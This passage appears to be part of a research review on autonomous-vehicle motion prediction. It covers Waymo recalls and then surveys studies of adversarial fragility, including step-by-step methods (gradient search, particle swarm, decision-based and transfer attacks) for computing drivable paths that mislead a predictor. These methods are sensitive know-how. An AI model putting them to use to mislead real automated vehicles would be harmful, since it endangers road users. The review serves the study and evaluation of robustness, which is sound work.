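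Several Waymo recalls in 2026 also concerned other parts of the driving task. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), from May, covers cars that could detect a flooded lane on a faster road and slow down without stopping. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because some had driven into closed freeway construction zones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six such events in Phoenix in April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise signs closing the ramps. In the Bay Area, they drove between cones because the software did not recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Forecasts of nearby traffic may have contributed to those other hazards, but Waymo does not identify a wrong forecast as the cause.

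The problem continued after the June update. On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One again concerns closed freeway lanes. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* counts eleven incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. California had already barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, and Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide. It was still working on a remedy on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

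The other November recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police officers were directing traffic. According to AutoSpies, a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing vehicles then briefly hid the officer, and the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The car should have kept following the officer's instruction while the officer was hidden. Waymo completed an update for this fault on 6 November.

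One earlier recall is hard to attribute to prediction or planning alone. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped for school buses sometimes moved off while the buses' red lights were still flashing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a release of 20 August that changed how the software predicted other agents' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes concluded that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and an existing planning rule made the car move out of the way. Waymo corrected the rule so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority. It knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

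### Limits of the recall evidence

Except in Tempe, the causal accounts come from the companies whose software failed. Each has an interest in presenting its failure as rare and already fixed, and Cruise called its 2022 crash a "singular, exceptional event". Even when NHTSA is involved, it has not necessarily checked the company's explanation. In *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter acknowledging Waymo's June recall, the agency summarises the defect and asks Waymo to confirm that the summary matches its own records. The NTSB's Tempe investigation was more independent, but it still relied on data from Uber, and an Uber executive and a Volvo director sat on the group that examined the automation.

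The school-bus recall weakens the usual assurance that a software update has solved a problem. NHTSA opened its investigation in 2025 after a media report about one incident. The Austin school district later listed 19 violations, at least five of them after Waymo said it had fixed the problem, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that in November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had occurred after the date of the remedy. The update may not have corrected the fault Waymo described, or the cars may have had other faults around school buses.

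Recalls also do not show how often wrong forecasts cause crashes. The number of recalled vehicles only shows how many carried the software. Of these cases, only the 2022 Cruise filing reports how many times the cars had performed the manoeuvre, with one crash in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across oncoming traffic. If such crashes occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for their true frequency runs from about 1 in 5 million turns to 1 in 22,000. Even a precise crash rate would leave out wrong forecasts that had no consequences.

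Official documents may not identify some crashes as caused by wrong predictions. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. The NTSB report does not give the causes of these rear-end collisions, which could include sudden braking for a falsely predicted conflict or an inattentive driver behind.

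### Overall crash rates

Waymo claims its cars have 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, 91% fewer with serious injuries and 92% fewer involving pedestrians, BGR reports. Waymo's own comparisons depend on choosing human drivers who face similar roads and traffic, and they do not apply to Zoox or to Cruise's former fleet.

If the figures are roughly right, Waymo's cars have injury crashes from all causes at about a fifth of the human rate, so wrong forecasts currently cause injury crashes at no more than that rate. But the software could still have a serious weakness in a rare situation. An injury-crash rate would not include the two collisions with the towed pickup, which injured nobody but revealed an error that the whole fleet shared. It would also leave out the school-bus violations and the closed-lane incidents. The overall rate is better evidence of how safe the cars have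 been in the traffic they have met, but the recalls better indicate which situations their software could not handle.

No company or investigator alleges in these documents that anyone tried to mislead the software. The woman in Tempe was crossing a road, the bus was slowing down and the tow truck was towing a pickup improperly. These cases show that road users can trigger a dangerous forecast without meaning to, sometimes by moving in unusual ways. They provide no evidence about how often an attacker could trigger one on purpose.

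## What adversarial fragility means, and the argument that it is dangerous

Researchers who study adversarial fragility look for dangerous forecasts. They start from a recorded scene, consider slightly different ways an agent could have moved, and search for the one that produces the worst forecast.

### Fragility as a worst case

Let g be the predictor, H an agent's history and Y the path the agent then took. A change to the history is written δ, and Δ(ε) is the set of changes that a perturbation bound ε allows. The predictor's fragility in that scene is then

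fragility(H, ε) = maximum, over all δ in Δ(ε), of error(g(H + δ), Y)

The error can be the ADE, the FDE or the displacement in one direction, such as to the left if the concern is a falsely predicted lane change. Zhang and colleagues set ε to 1 metre. The lanes in their data are about 3.7 metres wide and the cars 1.7 metres, so a car in the middle of its lane can move 1 metre either way without leaving it. They also kept speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration within limits taken from the data. A fragility figure means little without these details, because a predictor that stays accurate under changes of 10 centimetres may make large errors under changes of 1 metre.

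Even the constant-velocity rule can be fragile. Suppose it receives a position every half-second, calculates the velocity from the last two positions and forecasts six seconds ahead. Moving the last position 0.5 metres to the left adds 1 m/s of leftward velocity, so the end of the forecast moves by 0.5 + 6 × 1 = 6.5 metres, nearly two lanes. If the rule averages the velocity over the last 1.5 seconds instead, the end moves by only 2.5 metres, but the rule will be slower to detect a real lane change. Changing the history would not affect a predictor that ignored it, but that predictor would make large errors even when the history was correct.

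### Average error, noise, shift and ambiguity

A predictor's average error on recorded histories can be a poor guide to its fragility. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, attacked two predictors on two datasets. rounD contains traffic recorded at German roundabouts, and L-GAP contains left turns that people made in a driving simulator. They changed each history by altering the acceleration and steering behind it, so that a real car could drive the resulting path. The table gives the average displacement error (ADE) in metres.

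| Predictor and dataset | No attack | ε = 0.25 m | ε = 0.5 m | ε = 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, rounD | 0.116 | 4.989 | 5.562 | 6.335 |
| ADAPT, rounD | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.654 | 0.747 |
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | 0.473 | 0.663 | 0.844 | 2.057 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | 1.169 | 1.867 | 2.262 | 2.952 |

At the roundabouts, Trajectron++ was more than four times as accurate as ADAPT on the original histories. After changes of at most 25 centimetres to those histories, its error was more than seven times ADAPT's. In the simulator data, Trajectron++ was more accurate than ADAPT with and without an attack, so the predictor alone does not explain the roundabout results.

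ADAPT's error on rounD is slightly lower with a perturbation bound of 0.5 metres than with one of 0.25 metres. The maximum possible error cannot fall when the bound grows, because every change allowed by the smaller bound is still allowed. The search must therefore have missed the worst history at 0.5 metres. Attacks give only a lower limit on fragility, so a predictor that withstands one attack may still fail against a better search.

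Unlike an adversarial change, sensor noise is random. The same experiments also tested noise by adding random errors with a standard deviation of 0.25 metres to the unattacked rounD positions and averaging 20 forecasts. The ADE of Trajectron++ rose to 0.341 metres, compared with 4.989 metres for a deliberately chosen change of at most 0.25 metres. The comparison is not exact because averaging cancels some of the noise, but the random errors were often larger than the chosen ones and degraded the forecasts far less. A test with realistic sensor noise can therefore miss severe fragility.

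Distribution shift is a change in the kinds of scene a predictor is given, such as a move from Miami to Hong Kong, while fragility concerns small changes to one scene. The two can overlap. Zhang and colleagues noticed that adversarial histories often switch between speeding up and slowing down, which is rare in ordinary driving. Part of the error under attack may therefore arise because the altered history is unlike anything in the training data.

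A forecast can also miss because the future was uncertain. If drivers who approach a junction in a certain way turn half the time and go straight half the time, a predictor that gives each path a 50% probability is correct whatever the next driver does. Its forecast is fragile only if a small change in the approach shifts much of that probability from one path to the other without good reason.

### Three hard cases

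In practice, it is often difficult to say what counts as a good reason. Suppose a driver drifts 0.5 metres towards the next lane and then stays in her own. Suppose also that 2% of drivers change lanes in the next few seconds, and that such a drift precedes 60% of lane changes but also occurs with 5% of drivers who stay. Once the drift has appeared, the probability of a lane change is

0.02 × 0.6 / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 20%

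The lane change is now ten times as likely as before, so the correct forecast has changed, but the driver is still much more likely to stay in lane. Predicting the lane change with 90% probability is an overreaction. Predicting it with 20% probability is reasonable, even though this lowers the probability assigned to what the driver actually does.

A driver who feints a lane change begins steering as she would for a real one, then turns back. If the two movements are identical up to the moment of the forecast, no predictor can distinguish them, and a high probability for the lane change is correct. The ego vehicle may still brake unnecessarily, so a feint can create a hazard even when the forecast is the best possible given the observations.

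Suppose a pedestrian is walking towards the kerb. She may cross or wait, and a good forecast includes both possibilities. If the forecast is that she will cross and she stops instead, the error is due to ambiguity. The predictor would be fragile if shifting the position of her last step by a few centimetres changed the forecast from near-certain waiting to near-certain crossing.

The definition must therefore also require that the change leave the correct forecast roughly the same. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) include this condition in their definition of robustness in *Causal Agents*. They write f for the true relationship between a scene X and the future path Y, and they test only changes ΔX for which f(X + ΔX) = f(X) = Y. They changed scenes by deleting road users that did not matter, and people can judge reasonably well which ones those are. But nobody knows f when the change is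 to the movements of the agent whose path is being predicted.

### When the right forecast should change too

Most attacks alter the history, keep the recorded future as the correct answer and count the forecast's distance from it as error. But the altered history may point to a different future. Cao and colleagues accept that after a large change, nobody can tell whether the forecast moved because the model is weak or because the history now implies a different future. This is one reason they keep their changes small. In *Stay on Track*, Hallgarten, Kisa and colleagues (2023) doubt that even a small change avoids the problem. They argue that if a car swerves within its lane, a forecast that it will enter the opposite lane "could well be reasonable".

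Altering a vehicle's recorded history sometimes makes its recorded future physically impossible. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who wants to turn left across an automated car's path while the car predicts that he will not. If the altered approach leaves him unable to make the turn, the prediction is correct and the attack has failed. Zhang and colleagues had tried to prevent this by applying their limits on speed and acceleration across the join between the altered history and the original future. But those limits were loose, and in the 2025 experiments their method still produced histories that no car could drive.

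The 2025 paper addresses this by altering the past and the future together. It treats the whole movement as a series of accelerations and curvatures, and the search may change each acceleration by at most 2 m/s² and each curvature by at most 0.05 per metre. The altered history must stay within 0.9 metres of the recorded positions. The altered future must stay within 0.9 metres of the recorded path, but the car may be further along it or further back. The researchers still measure the prediction error against the recorded future, but the attacking car can now follow nearly the same path.

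On left turns in L-GAP, with 1.2 seconds of history and a 1.2-second prediction horizon, Trajectron++ had an average displacement error (ADE) of 0.115 metres on the original histories. The error rose to 4.045 metres when the attack could move positions freely, 1.030 metres when a car had to be able to drive the altered history, and 0.250 metres when the future also had to stay close to the recorded path. On these figures, 97% of the error added by the unconstrained attack was an artefact of impossible movements and unreachable futures.

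That overstates the case, because the last search did not find the worst history. A second search, which aimed to increase the final error, produced an ADE of 0.581 metres under the same restrictions and 1.059 metres without the restriction on the future. That restriction therefore removed about half of the added error, but it also roughly halved the largest change to the history, from 0.86 to 0.46 metres on average, so the experiment doesn't show how the errors would compare for changes of equal size.

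The roundabout results are stronger evidence against the physical objection. Schumann and colleagues used this kind of restricted attack throughout their 2026 experiments, and the error of Trajectron++ on rounD still rose from 12 centimetres to 5 metres.

These restrictions ensure that the future is possible, but not that it is likely. A car that drifts and then straightens obeys the laws of physics, but a forecast that it would change lanes may still have been the best guess. To find out, researchers would need to know how often drivers who move this way go on to change lanes. The answer matters for judging the predictor, but it matters less to the people in the ego vehicle, who face the same danger whether or not the wrong forecast was a reasonable guess.

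In 2025, Schumann and colleagues also searched for movements that end in a collision but leave the forecast largely unchanged. About 72% of the altered paths hit the ego vehicle, although the largest change to each observed history averaged only 5 to 7 centimetres. This is weaker evidence of fragility than it seems, because the attacker can also steer differently after the last observation. Any nearby driver can swerve in the next 1.2 seconds, and no predictor can rule that out from past motion.

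### Changing the road

The correct-future objection is weaker when researchers alter the road, because a forecast that leaves the road is usually wrong whatever the driver intends. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, took scenes from the first Argoverse dataset and added single bends, double bends or ripples to the road, starting 5 metres in front of the vehicle. They left the road behind the vehicle unchanged, and altered the vehicle's history only if it was going too fast for the bend. They then slowed it to √(μgR), where μ is the friction coefficient (0.7), g is gravity and R is the radius of the tightest curve. For a 20-metre radius this gives 11.7 m/s, or 42 km/h.

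For each scene and predictor, the researchers tried 60 variants and kept the one that put the largest part of the forecast off the road. The table shows the share of scenes in which at least one predicted position was off the road.

| Predictor | Original roads | Worst altered road |
|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2% | 82% |
| WIMP | 1% | 63% |
| LaneGCN | 1% | 66% |
| Rule-based lane following | 0% | 0% |

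The rule-based model's success shows that a vehicle could drive the altered roads. Bahari and colleagues also searched maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for similar layouts, and found real places where LaneGCN's forecasts left the road. They do not report how common such places are. The 66% is a worst case and is a poor guide to how often LaneGCN would fail on an ordinary bend. With the gentlest alterations, the figure was 8%.

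Bahari and colleagues suspect that the models rely too heavily on the history. In most training scenes, the past few seconds indicate where the vehicle is going, so a model can do well while making little use of the map. Hallgarten and colleagues repeated the test with LaneGCN and another predictor, MultiPath++, and found that the forecasts hardly changed when the road did, which supports this explanation. They then gave the models positions measured along and across each possible lane instead of ordinary coordinates, and the off-road forecasts on altered roads fell by more than 90%. On the original roads, this change raised LaneGCN's best-of-six ADE from 0.645 to 0.737 metres, while removing the history altogether raised it to 0.983 metres.

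The forecast changes too little in these tests, where the road is altered, and too much in the attacks on histories. Heavy reliance on the history could explain both errors, but neither study tested whether the predictors that fail on altered roads are also the easiest to mislead through the history.

### Removing agents that do not matter

Roelofs and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, tested motion predictors by removing other road users from scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. For each scene, five people marked every agent that might influence the automated vehicle. An agent counted as relevant if any of the five marked it, and on average only 13% of agents were relevant. The researchers then deleted the irrelevant agents and had the models predict the automated vehicle's own path again.

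The paper reports a 25% to 38% change in best-of-six ADE. This is the average size of the change in each scene, in either direction, rather than the increase in average error. For MultiPath++, the changes averaged 0.141 metres, or 37.5% of the original average error, but the average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. The forecast improved in 43% of scenes. The error changed by no more than 0.1 metres in most scenes, but by more than 1 metre in a small number and by as much as 8 metres in some. In one of these scenes with larger changes, the model no longer predicted the right turn that the vehicle made.

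To check that the recorded future was not distorting the result, the researchers also compared the forecasts from before and after the deletion with each other. They drew each set of six paths on a half-metre grid and measured how much the two sets overlapped. Removing all the irrelevant agents had a large effect on this measure too.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the models may use parked or distant cars to infer where the road is, or that they were trained on too few nearly empty scenes. If the second explanation is right, the result partly reflects distribution shift. Deleting all the irrelevant agents changed the error by 0.131 metres on average across the models, while deleting only as many of them as there were relevant agents changed it by 0.051 metres. The test applies one fixed change to each scene and does not search for the worst one, so it measures sensitivity and gives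 only weak evidence of fragility.

*Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (Rahimi, Luan et al., 2023) questions whether the deleted agents were irrelevant. The labellers judged agents one at a time, but the agents were then deleted in groups. If two pedestrians are each enough to block a car's path, deleting one changes nothing, but deleting both lets the car go. The labellers were also not expected to trace indirect effects, such as the first car in a queue making the fifth one brake.

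Rahimi and colleagues avoided these problems by simulating crowds of pedestrians, so that they could remove one person, rerun the scene and see how the others behaved. The six models they tested changed their predictions very little when an irrelevant person was removed. Their errors were roughly ten times as large when the person was relevant, and AutoBot, which was examined more closely, usually underestimated that person's influence. The comparison is somewhat uneven because a model has more room for error when the true effect is large. The simulated pedestrians also follow simple rules, so the result may not apply to traffic. Still, it suggests that part of the sensitivity in the Waymo data came from removing many agents at once, and that failing to account for a relevant agent may be the more serious weakness.

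### The argument from fragility to danger

Fragility is a property of a predictor, whereas a hazard is a state of the whole system. The argument that connects them has four premises:

1. Planners act on forecasts.
2. Small, physically possible changes in how an agent moves can cause large forecast errors.
3. Planners and safety layers do not absorb those errors.
4. Such movements will occur, through malice or by chance.

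Therefore, fragile prediction creates hazards for vehicles and robots.

Evidence on the first premise comes from changing a forecast while keeping the rest of the scene fixed and checking whether the plan changes. The result may differ between systems, because a planner that gives forecasts little weight depends on them less than one that commits to the most probable path. An end-to-end network may have no explicit forecast to change.

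The second premise concerns errors caused by movements that a car or person could make and still continue as recorded. It is stronger if these errors appear in many predictors and scenes, especially in the systems companies use, and weaker if better training removes them with little loss of ordinary accuracy.

Researchers need closed-loop tests to check the third premise, with the planner receiving new forecasts as the scene unfolds and any safety layer switched on. They also have to run each scene without the attack, because planners sometimes crash even with perfect forecasts. The relevant outcomes are collisions, near misses and unnecessary hard braking.

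The evidence needed for the fourth premise depends on whether the prediction failure is caused deliberately or by chance. In the attack that Zhang and colleagues describe, the attacker needs the predictor's parameters or at least the ability to query it. The attacker must also forecast the surrounding traffic and then follow the calculated path exactly, perhaps by letting software drive. Whether anyone would do this depends partly on whether there are easier ways to make an automated car crash.

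The probability of a failure by chance depends on how many ordinary movements have the same effect as an adversarial one, which a worst-case result does not measure. Suppose a car makes forecasts for 20 agents ten times a second, or 720,000 an hour. If one movement in 10 million misled the predictor badly, the car would make such an error about every 14 hours. Most of these errors might last a tenth of a second and have no effect. A fault that persisted over many similar movements would be rarer but much more dangerous, so researchers need to measure how long errors last as well as how often they occur.

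The four premises must also hold for the same movements. If the largest errors come from movements that only an optimiser would find, and the movements that occur by chance cause errors that planners can handle safely, each premise could be true of some movements without any vehicle being in danger.

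## How a predictor can be misled on purpose

Most research on deliberately misleading a predictor concerns crafted driving. The attacker uses software to calculate an ordinary-looking path meant to cause a bad forecast, then drives it near an automated car without touching the car's sensors or computers. The aim may be to make the predictor forecast a false lane change or miss a real one.

### From a goal to a path

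The attacker first needs a number that rises as the forecast gets worse in the way he wants. Zhang and colleagues used six such objectives: the ADE, the FDE, and the forecast's average deviation to the left, right, front or rear of the path the car really takes. For the left,

left deviation = average over the horizon of (forecast position − actual position) · (unit vector pointing left)

If every forecast position is 2 metres too far left and 3 metres too far forward, the left deviation is 2 metres, the front deviation is 3 metres and the average displacement error (ADE) is √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6 metres. To fake a lane change to the left, the attacker maximises the left deviation and ignores the other measures. Schumann and colleagues list two more specific goals from other work. One is to bring the forecast as close as possible to a path the attacker has chosen. The other is to bring it close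 to the ego vehicle's path, so that the predictor forecasts a collision that will not happen.

The attacker also needs limits that keep the path drivable and unremarkable. Besides the 1-metre perturbation bound, Zhang and colleagues limited speed and acceleration to within three standard deviations of each dataset's average. For nuScenes, this allowed forward acceleration or braking of up to 2.6 m/s², which is moderate driving. The limit for Apolloscape, another dataset of city traffic, was 9.9 m/s², about the most that ordinary tyres can provide.

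The search for the worst path then runs as follows:

1. Add a small random change to the recorded positions.
2. If the new path breaks any limit, multiply the whole change by the largest factor between 0 and 1 that brings the path back within all of them.
3. Run the predictor on the altered history and calculate the objective.
4. Calculate the gradient, which is how much the objective would rise or fall if each coordinate moved slightly, and shift the coordinates in the directions that raise it.
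5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, up to 100 times in these experiments, and keep the best result.

In symbols, each round replaces the change δ with roughly

δ ← θ × (δ + α × gradient of the objective)

where α is the step size and θ is the shrinking factor from step 2. This is a form of projected gradient descent. Calculating the gradient requires the predictor's internal parameters, so the attack is white-box.

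Zhang and colleagues used particle swarm optimisation to model an attacker who can only submit histories and read the forecasts. Ten candidate changes move through the space of allowed changes, and each tends towards the best ones found so far. This black-box search did about as well as the gradient-based attack. An Apolloscape history has six positions, so the attacker has only 12 numbers to choose, compared with many thousands in an attack on a camera image.

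### Misleading several forecasts with one path

A predictor that runs ten times a second replaces a bad forecast a tenth of a second later. *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) therefore argues that an attacker must mislead consecutive forecasts to keep a replanning car making the same wrong decision. The usual method is to sum the attacker's objective over all the forecasts in the chosen period and search for the single path that maximises the total.

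Misleading several forecasts in a row is harder than misleading one because their histories overlap. To mislead six Apolloscape forecasts, the attacker chooses 11 positions. The first forecast uses positions 1 to 6, the second uses 2 to 7, and so on. Position 6 appears in all six histories, as the newest point in the first and the oldest in the last. Shifting it may work well at one place in the history but do nothing at another.

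Suppose the predictor simply extends the movement between the last two positions, half a second apart. To make it forecast a leftward drift of 1 m/s, the attacker has to move 0.5 metres to the left in that half-second. To produce the same forecast six times in a row, he has to move 3 metres, which is nearly a full lane change. If he may stray at most 1 metre from his normal path and starts at the right-hand limit, he can produce the false forecast only four times in a row. Learned predictors respond to more than the last two positions, which gives the attacker more options, but he still has to use the same positions for successive forecasts.

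### The first results

Zhang and colleagues attacked three predictors: FQA (a recurrent network), GRIP++ (which combines convolutions with a recurrent network) and Trajectron++. They used 100 scenes each from nuScenes, Apolloscape and NGSIM (highway recordings). When the white-box attack could shift observed positions by at most 1 metre and targeted a single forecast, it raised the average displacement error by 167% and the final displacement error by 150% on average. In 62.2% of attacks, the average deviation exceeded 1.85 metres, half the width of a lane.

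The count appears to include forward and backward deviations, for which half a lane is an arbitrary threshold. The average increase also hides large differences between predictors. On the highway recordings, ADE rose from 7.29 to 9.24 metres for GRIP++ and from 2.31 to 9.64 metres for Trajectron++.

The researchers tested tighter bounds and longer attacks only on Apolloscape, where the basic attack affected ADE more than it did on average.

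| Attack on Apolloscape | Rise in ADE | Rise in FDE | Average sideways deviation | Average forward or backward deviation | Above 1.85 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m bound, one forecast | 239% | 206% | 2.49 m | 6.31 m | 53.6% |
| 0.2 m bound, one forecast | 86% | 80% | 1.31 m | 1.40 m | 27% |
| Forecasts over 3 seconds | 142% | 127% | 0.95 m | 1.55 m | 22% |

A change of 20 centimetres nearly doubled the error, and most drivers would not notice a change that small in another car's path. When the attack covered three seconds of forecasts, the average sideways deviation fell by more than half, to about a quarter of a lane. Those three seconds contained only six forecasts, because the Apolloscape dataset has two positions per second. A car that forecasts ten times a second would make about 30 in the same period, and the path would have to mislead all of them.

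The attacker does not need to know much about the surrounding traffic, because the forecast for the attacker's car depends mainly on that car's own history. In 75 scenes, Zhang and colleagues had the attacker predict the other vehicles' movements instead of knowing them in advance, and the errors were still 95% as large as with advance knowledge. Removing half or all of the other vehicles also made no clear difference to the error under attack.

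Making a forecast inaccurate is easier than making it wrong in a particular dangerous way. In the left-turn experiments of Schumann and colleagues in 2025, one attack aimed to make Trajectron++ forecast a collision with the ego vehicle. Even when it could move positions in ways no car could follow, the attack raised the share of forecasts that included a collision only from 1.5% to 2%, while the average displacement error (ADE) rose from 0.115 to about 1.4 metres. The forecasts covered only 1.2 seconds, which gave a false path little time to reach the ego vehicle, so longer forecasts may be easier to turn into false collisions.

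### The dispute over vehicle dynamics

Cao and colleagues argued later in 2022 that this search often produced paths that no car could drive. They objected, among other things, that the search takes its limits from the data, and that the largest acceleration in nuScenes exceeds 20 m/s², twice what a sports car can manage. This objection is only partly fair, because Zhang and colleagues list a limit of 2.6 m/s² for nuScenes.

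The objection about turning is stronger, because the search limited sideways acceleration rather than the curvature of the path. Sideways acceleration equals speed squared times curvature, so the limit allows very tight turns at low speed. At 1 m/s, the nuScenes limit of 0.94 m/s² allows a turn with a radius of about 1.1 metres, whereas an ordinary car needs around 5. A limit on curvature would rule this out at any speed, because curvature depends directly on how far the front wheels can turn. With only two positions per second, it is also hard to tell what the car would have to do between them.

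Cao and colleagues instead proposed an attack called AdvDO, which first reconstructs a finely spaced path through the recorded positions. It then searches over accelerations and curvatures, which the kinematic bicycle model turns into positions. Penalties discourage paths that stray more than about 1 metre from the original, exceed a real car's limits or come close to other vehicles. The table gives the ADE in metres over 150 nuScenes scenes, for the versions of the predictors that use a map.

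| Attack | AgentFormer | Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 | 1.88 |
| Earlier search, original limits | 2.34 | 2.53 |
| Earlier search, corrected limits | 1.88 | 1.93 |
| AdvDO, car ends in its recorded state | 2.23 | 2.48 |
| AdvDO, car starts in its recorded state | 3.39 | 3.20 |

With the original limits, 10% of the paths against AgentFormer broke the curvature limit. Correcting the limits removed about 90% of the added error. However, AdvDO found drivable paths with far larger errors, so the figure of 1.88 metres mostly reflects how poorly the old search works under tight limits, rather than how robust the predictors are to realistic driving. The shrinking step may explain this, since one point that turns too sharply shrinks the change at every other point as well. Cao and colleagues also gave both methods 30 search steps, compared with up to 100 in the original experiments.

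AdvDO's highest figure, an 85% increase in AgentFormer's ADE, also needs some caution. It comes from attacks in which the car only has to start in its recorded state. The car's position, speed and heading at the moment of the forecast can then differ from the recording, so the recorded future may no longer be the right answer. When the car has to end in its recorded state, the increase is 22%. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to the importance of the car's current state to the predictor, which is probably also a factor. The 22% increase is the safer estimate of how much a drivable trajectory can mislead the predictor here, although a better search might find a larger one.

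The sampling rate also affects what counts as a small change. If one position moves sideways by d while its neighbours stay fixed, the car needs a sideways acceleration of about 2d/Δt², where Δt is the time between positions. For 20 centimetres, that is 1.6 m/s² at two positions per second and 40 m/s² at ten. In 2025, Schumann and colleagues ran the earlier search on data with ten positions per second, and the paths that raised Trajectron++'s ADE to 3.07 metres required an average acceleration of 49 m/s², about five times gravity. A perturbation bound in metres is therefore weak evidence that a path is realistic unless the researchers also limit the car's controls.

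To check that AdvDO's paths also looked legal, Cao and colleagues showed 50 of them on a map to five licensed drivers, who on average judged 2.2 of the 50 to break a traffic rule. This suggests that most of the paths were legal, but drivers looking at a path on a map may not notice an odd pattern of speeding up and slowing down.

### Smoother paths

*SA-Attack* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2024) creates a misleading path in two steps. It first searches for the positions that most mislead the predictor, with the only limit being that each stays within 1 metre of the original. A simulated car then roughly follows those positions by steering towards a point some distance ahead. Its steering can change only gradually, and at the end it steers towards the first position of the recorded future, so the path joins the real one smoothly.

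The ADE of Trajectron++ and GRIP++ on nuScenes and Apolloscape rose by 120% on average and the FDE by 82%. When Trajectron++ used a map, its ADE on nuScenes rose from 1.99 to 5.34 metres. These errors are larger than AdvDO's, but the methods cannot be ranked on them because the papers used different scenes and search settings. No path needed an acceleration above 1.8 m/s², whereas about 10% of those from the earlier search exceeded 6 m/s², so a large error does not require violent driving. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker needs the predictor's parameters, which limits the method's practical use.

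### Attacks that need only a yes or no

*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. The attacker learns only whether an altered history succeeded, for example whether it moved the forecast more than 2 metres sideways. The search starts with a large change that succeeds and then shrinks it. It alternates between a step that keeps the distance from the original path about the same and a step towards that path, accepting each only if the attack still succeeds. The search follows the boundary between success and failure until it can get no closer to the original.

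The attack made a vehicle appear to be turning, speeding up or slowing down in 41% to 81% of cases, depending on the predictor and dataset. A path counted as a success only if it was also drivable under the vehicle model from SA-Attack. A separate version of the attack multiplied the average displacement error by 1.9 to 4.2. The attack outperformed two other black-box methods, but Li and colleagues set the size of the allowed changes by running their own attack first, which may have favoured that attack.

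In the experiments, a program computes the yes-or-no answer from the forecast and the vehicle's true future path. An attacker on the road sees neither, only whether the automated car brakes or moves over. The attack also needs up to 1,000 such answers per scene. At ten forecasts a second, this would take 100 seconds, with the same traffic situation repeated exactly for each forecast. The method could work on a copy of the predictor or in a simulator, but Li and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could learn enough from a real car's behaviour.

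The main practical advance is therefore that the attacker no longer needs gradients. Zhang and colleagues' particle search had already removed that need and also takes about 1,000 trials, but it requires the size of the error, not just whether the error passes a threshold.

### Attacks that carry over to another model

An attacker without access to the target predictor could calculate the path on a different one. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, 90% of the transferred paths increased the error at least somewhat. But the transferred paths produced only about 63% as much error in FQA as in the predictor they were designed for, about 41% in GRIP++, and about 16% in Trajectron++. The researchers suspect that Trajectron++ resists transferred attacks because it uses more information about each vehicle's motion.

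AdvDO's paths transferred much better between versions of the same predictor with and without a map, keeping at least 77% of their effect. Cao and colleagues take this as evidence that black-box attacks on real cars are feasible. The result supports that conclusion only if the attacker can build something close to the company's own model. The systems companies describe use richer inputs and much more data than either research predictor, so they are more like the hard case in the first experiment.

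### Are newer predictors less fragile?

In *STEP*, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) tested four newer predictors on the German roundabout data: ADAPT, AutoBot, FJMP and Wayformer. They limited the attacker's controls and future path. The table gives the best-of-six ADE in metres for three predictors trained on that data. Each pair of attack columns shows results for attacks calculated with a different predictor.

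| Predictor | No attack | Designed for ADAPT, 0.25 m | Designed for ADAPT, 1 m | Designed for AutoBot, 0.25 m | Designed for AutoBot, 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 1.74 | 1.82 | 2.32 | 1.62 | 1.79 |
| AutoBot | 1.65 | 14.48 | 14.49 | 14.48 | 14.49 |
| FJMP | 2.02 | 12.60 | 12.52 | 12.62 | 12.57 |

As expected, an attack designed for ADAPT raises its error by about a third at a 1-metre bound and by less at smaller bounds, and attacks designed for AutoBot hardly affect it. But the attack designed for ADAPT makes AutoBot's error almost nine times as large, and Wayformer also does very badly. Schumann and colleagues conclude that an attacker may not need access to the specific model in a car.

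The AutoBot and FJMP results are too uniform to support this firmly. AutoBot's error is practically the same whether the attack was designed for AutoBot or for ADAPT, and whether the bound is 25 centimetres or 1 metre. A successful adversarial search should cause more error in the model it was designed for, and more when the bound is larger. The error may come from something common to all the altered histories, such as the attack's smoothing, which the researchers suggest as a reason why ADAPT sometimes improved. Applying the same processing without the search would show how much of the error the search causes.

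Training data also made a difference. When AutoBot learned only from Argoverse 2, the attack raised its error from 5.0 to about 9.3 metres, a much smaller relative increase. Schumann and colleagues suggest that larger and more varied training data may help. But the model was already inaccurate on roundabouts before the attack, so it had less accuracy to lose, and its error under attack was still more than two and a half times that of ADAPT with the same training.

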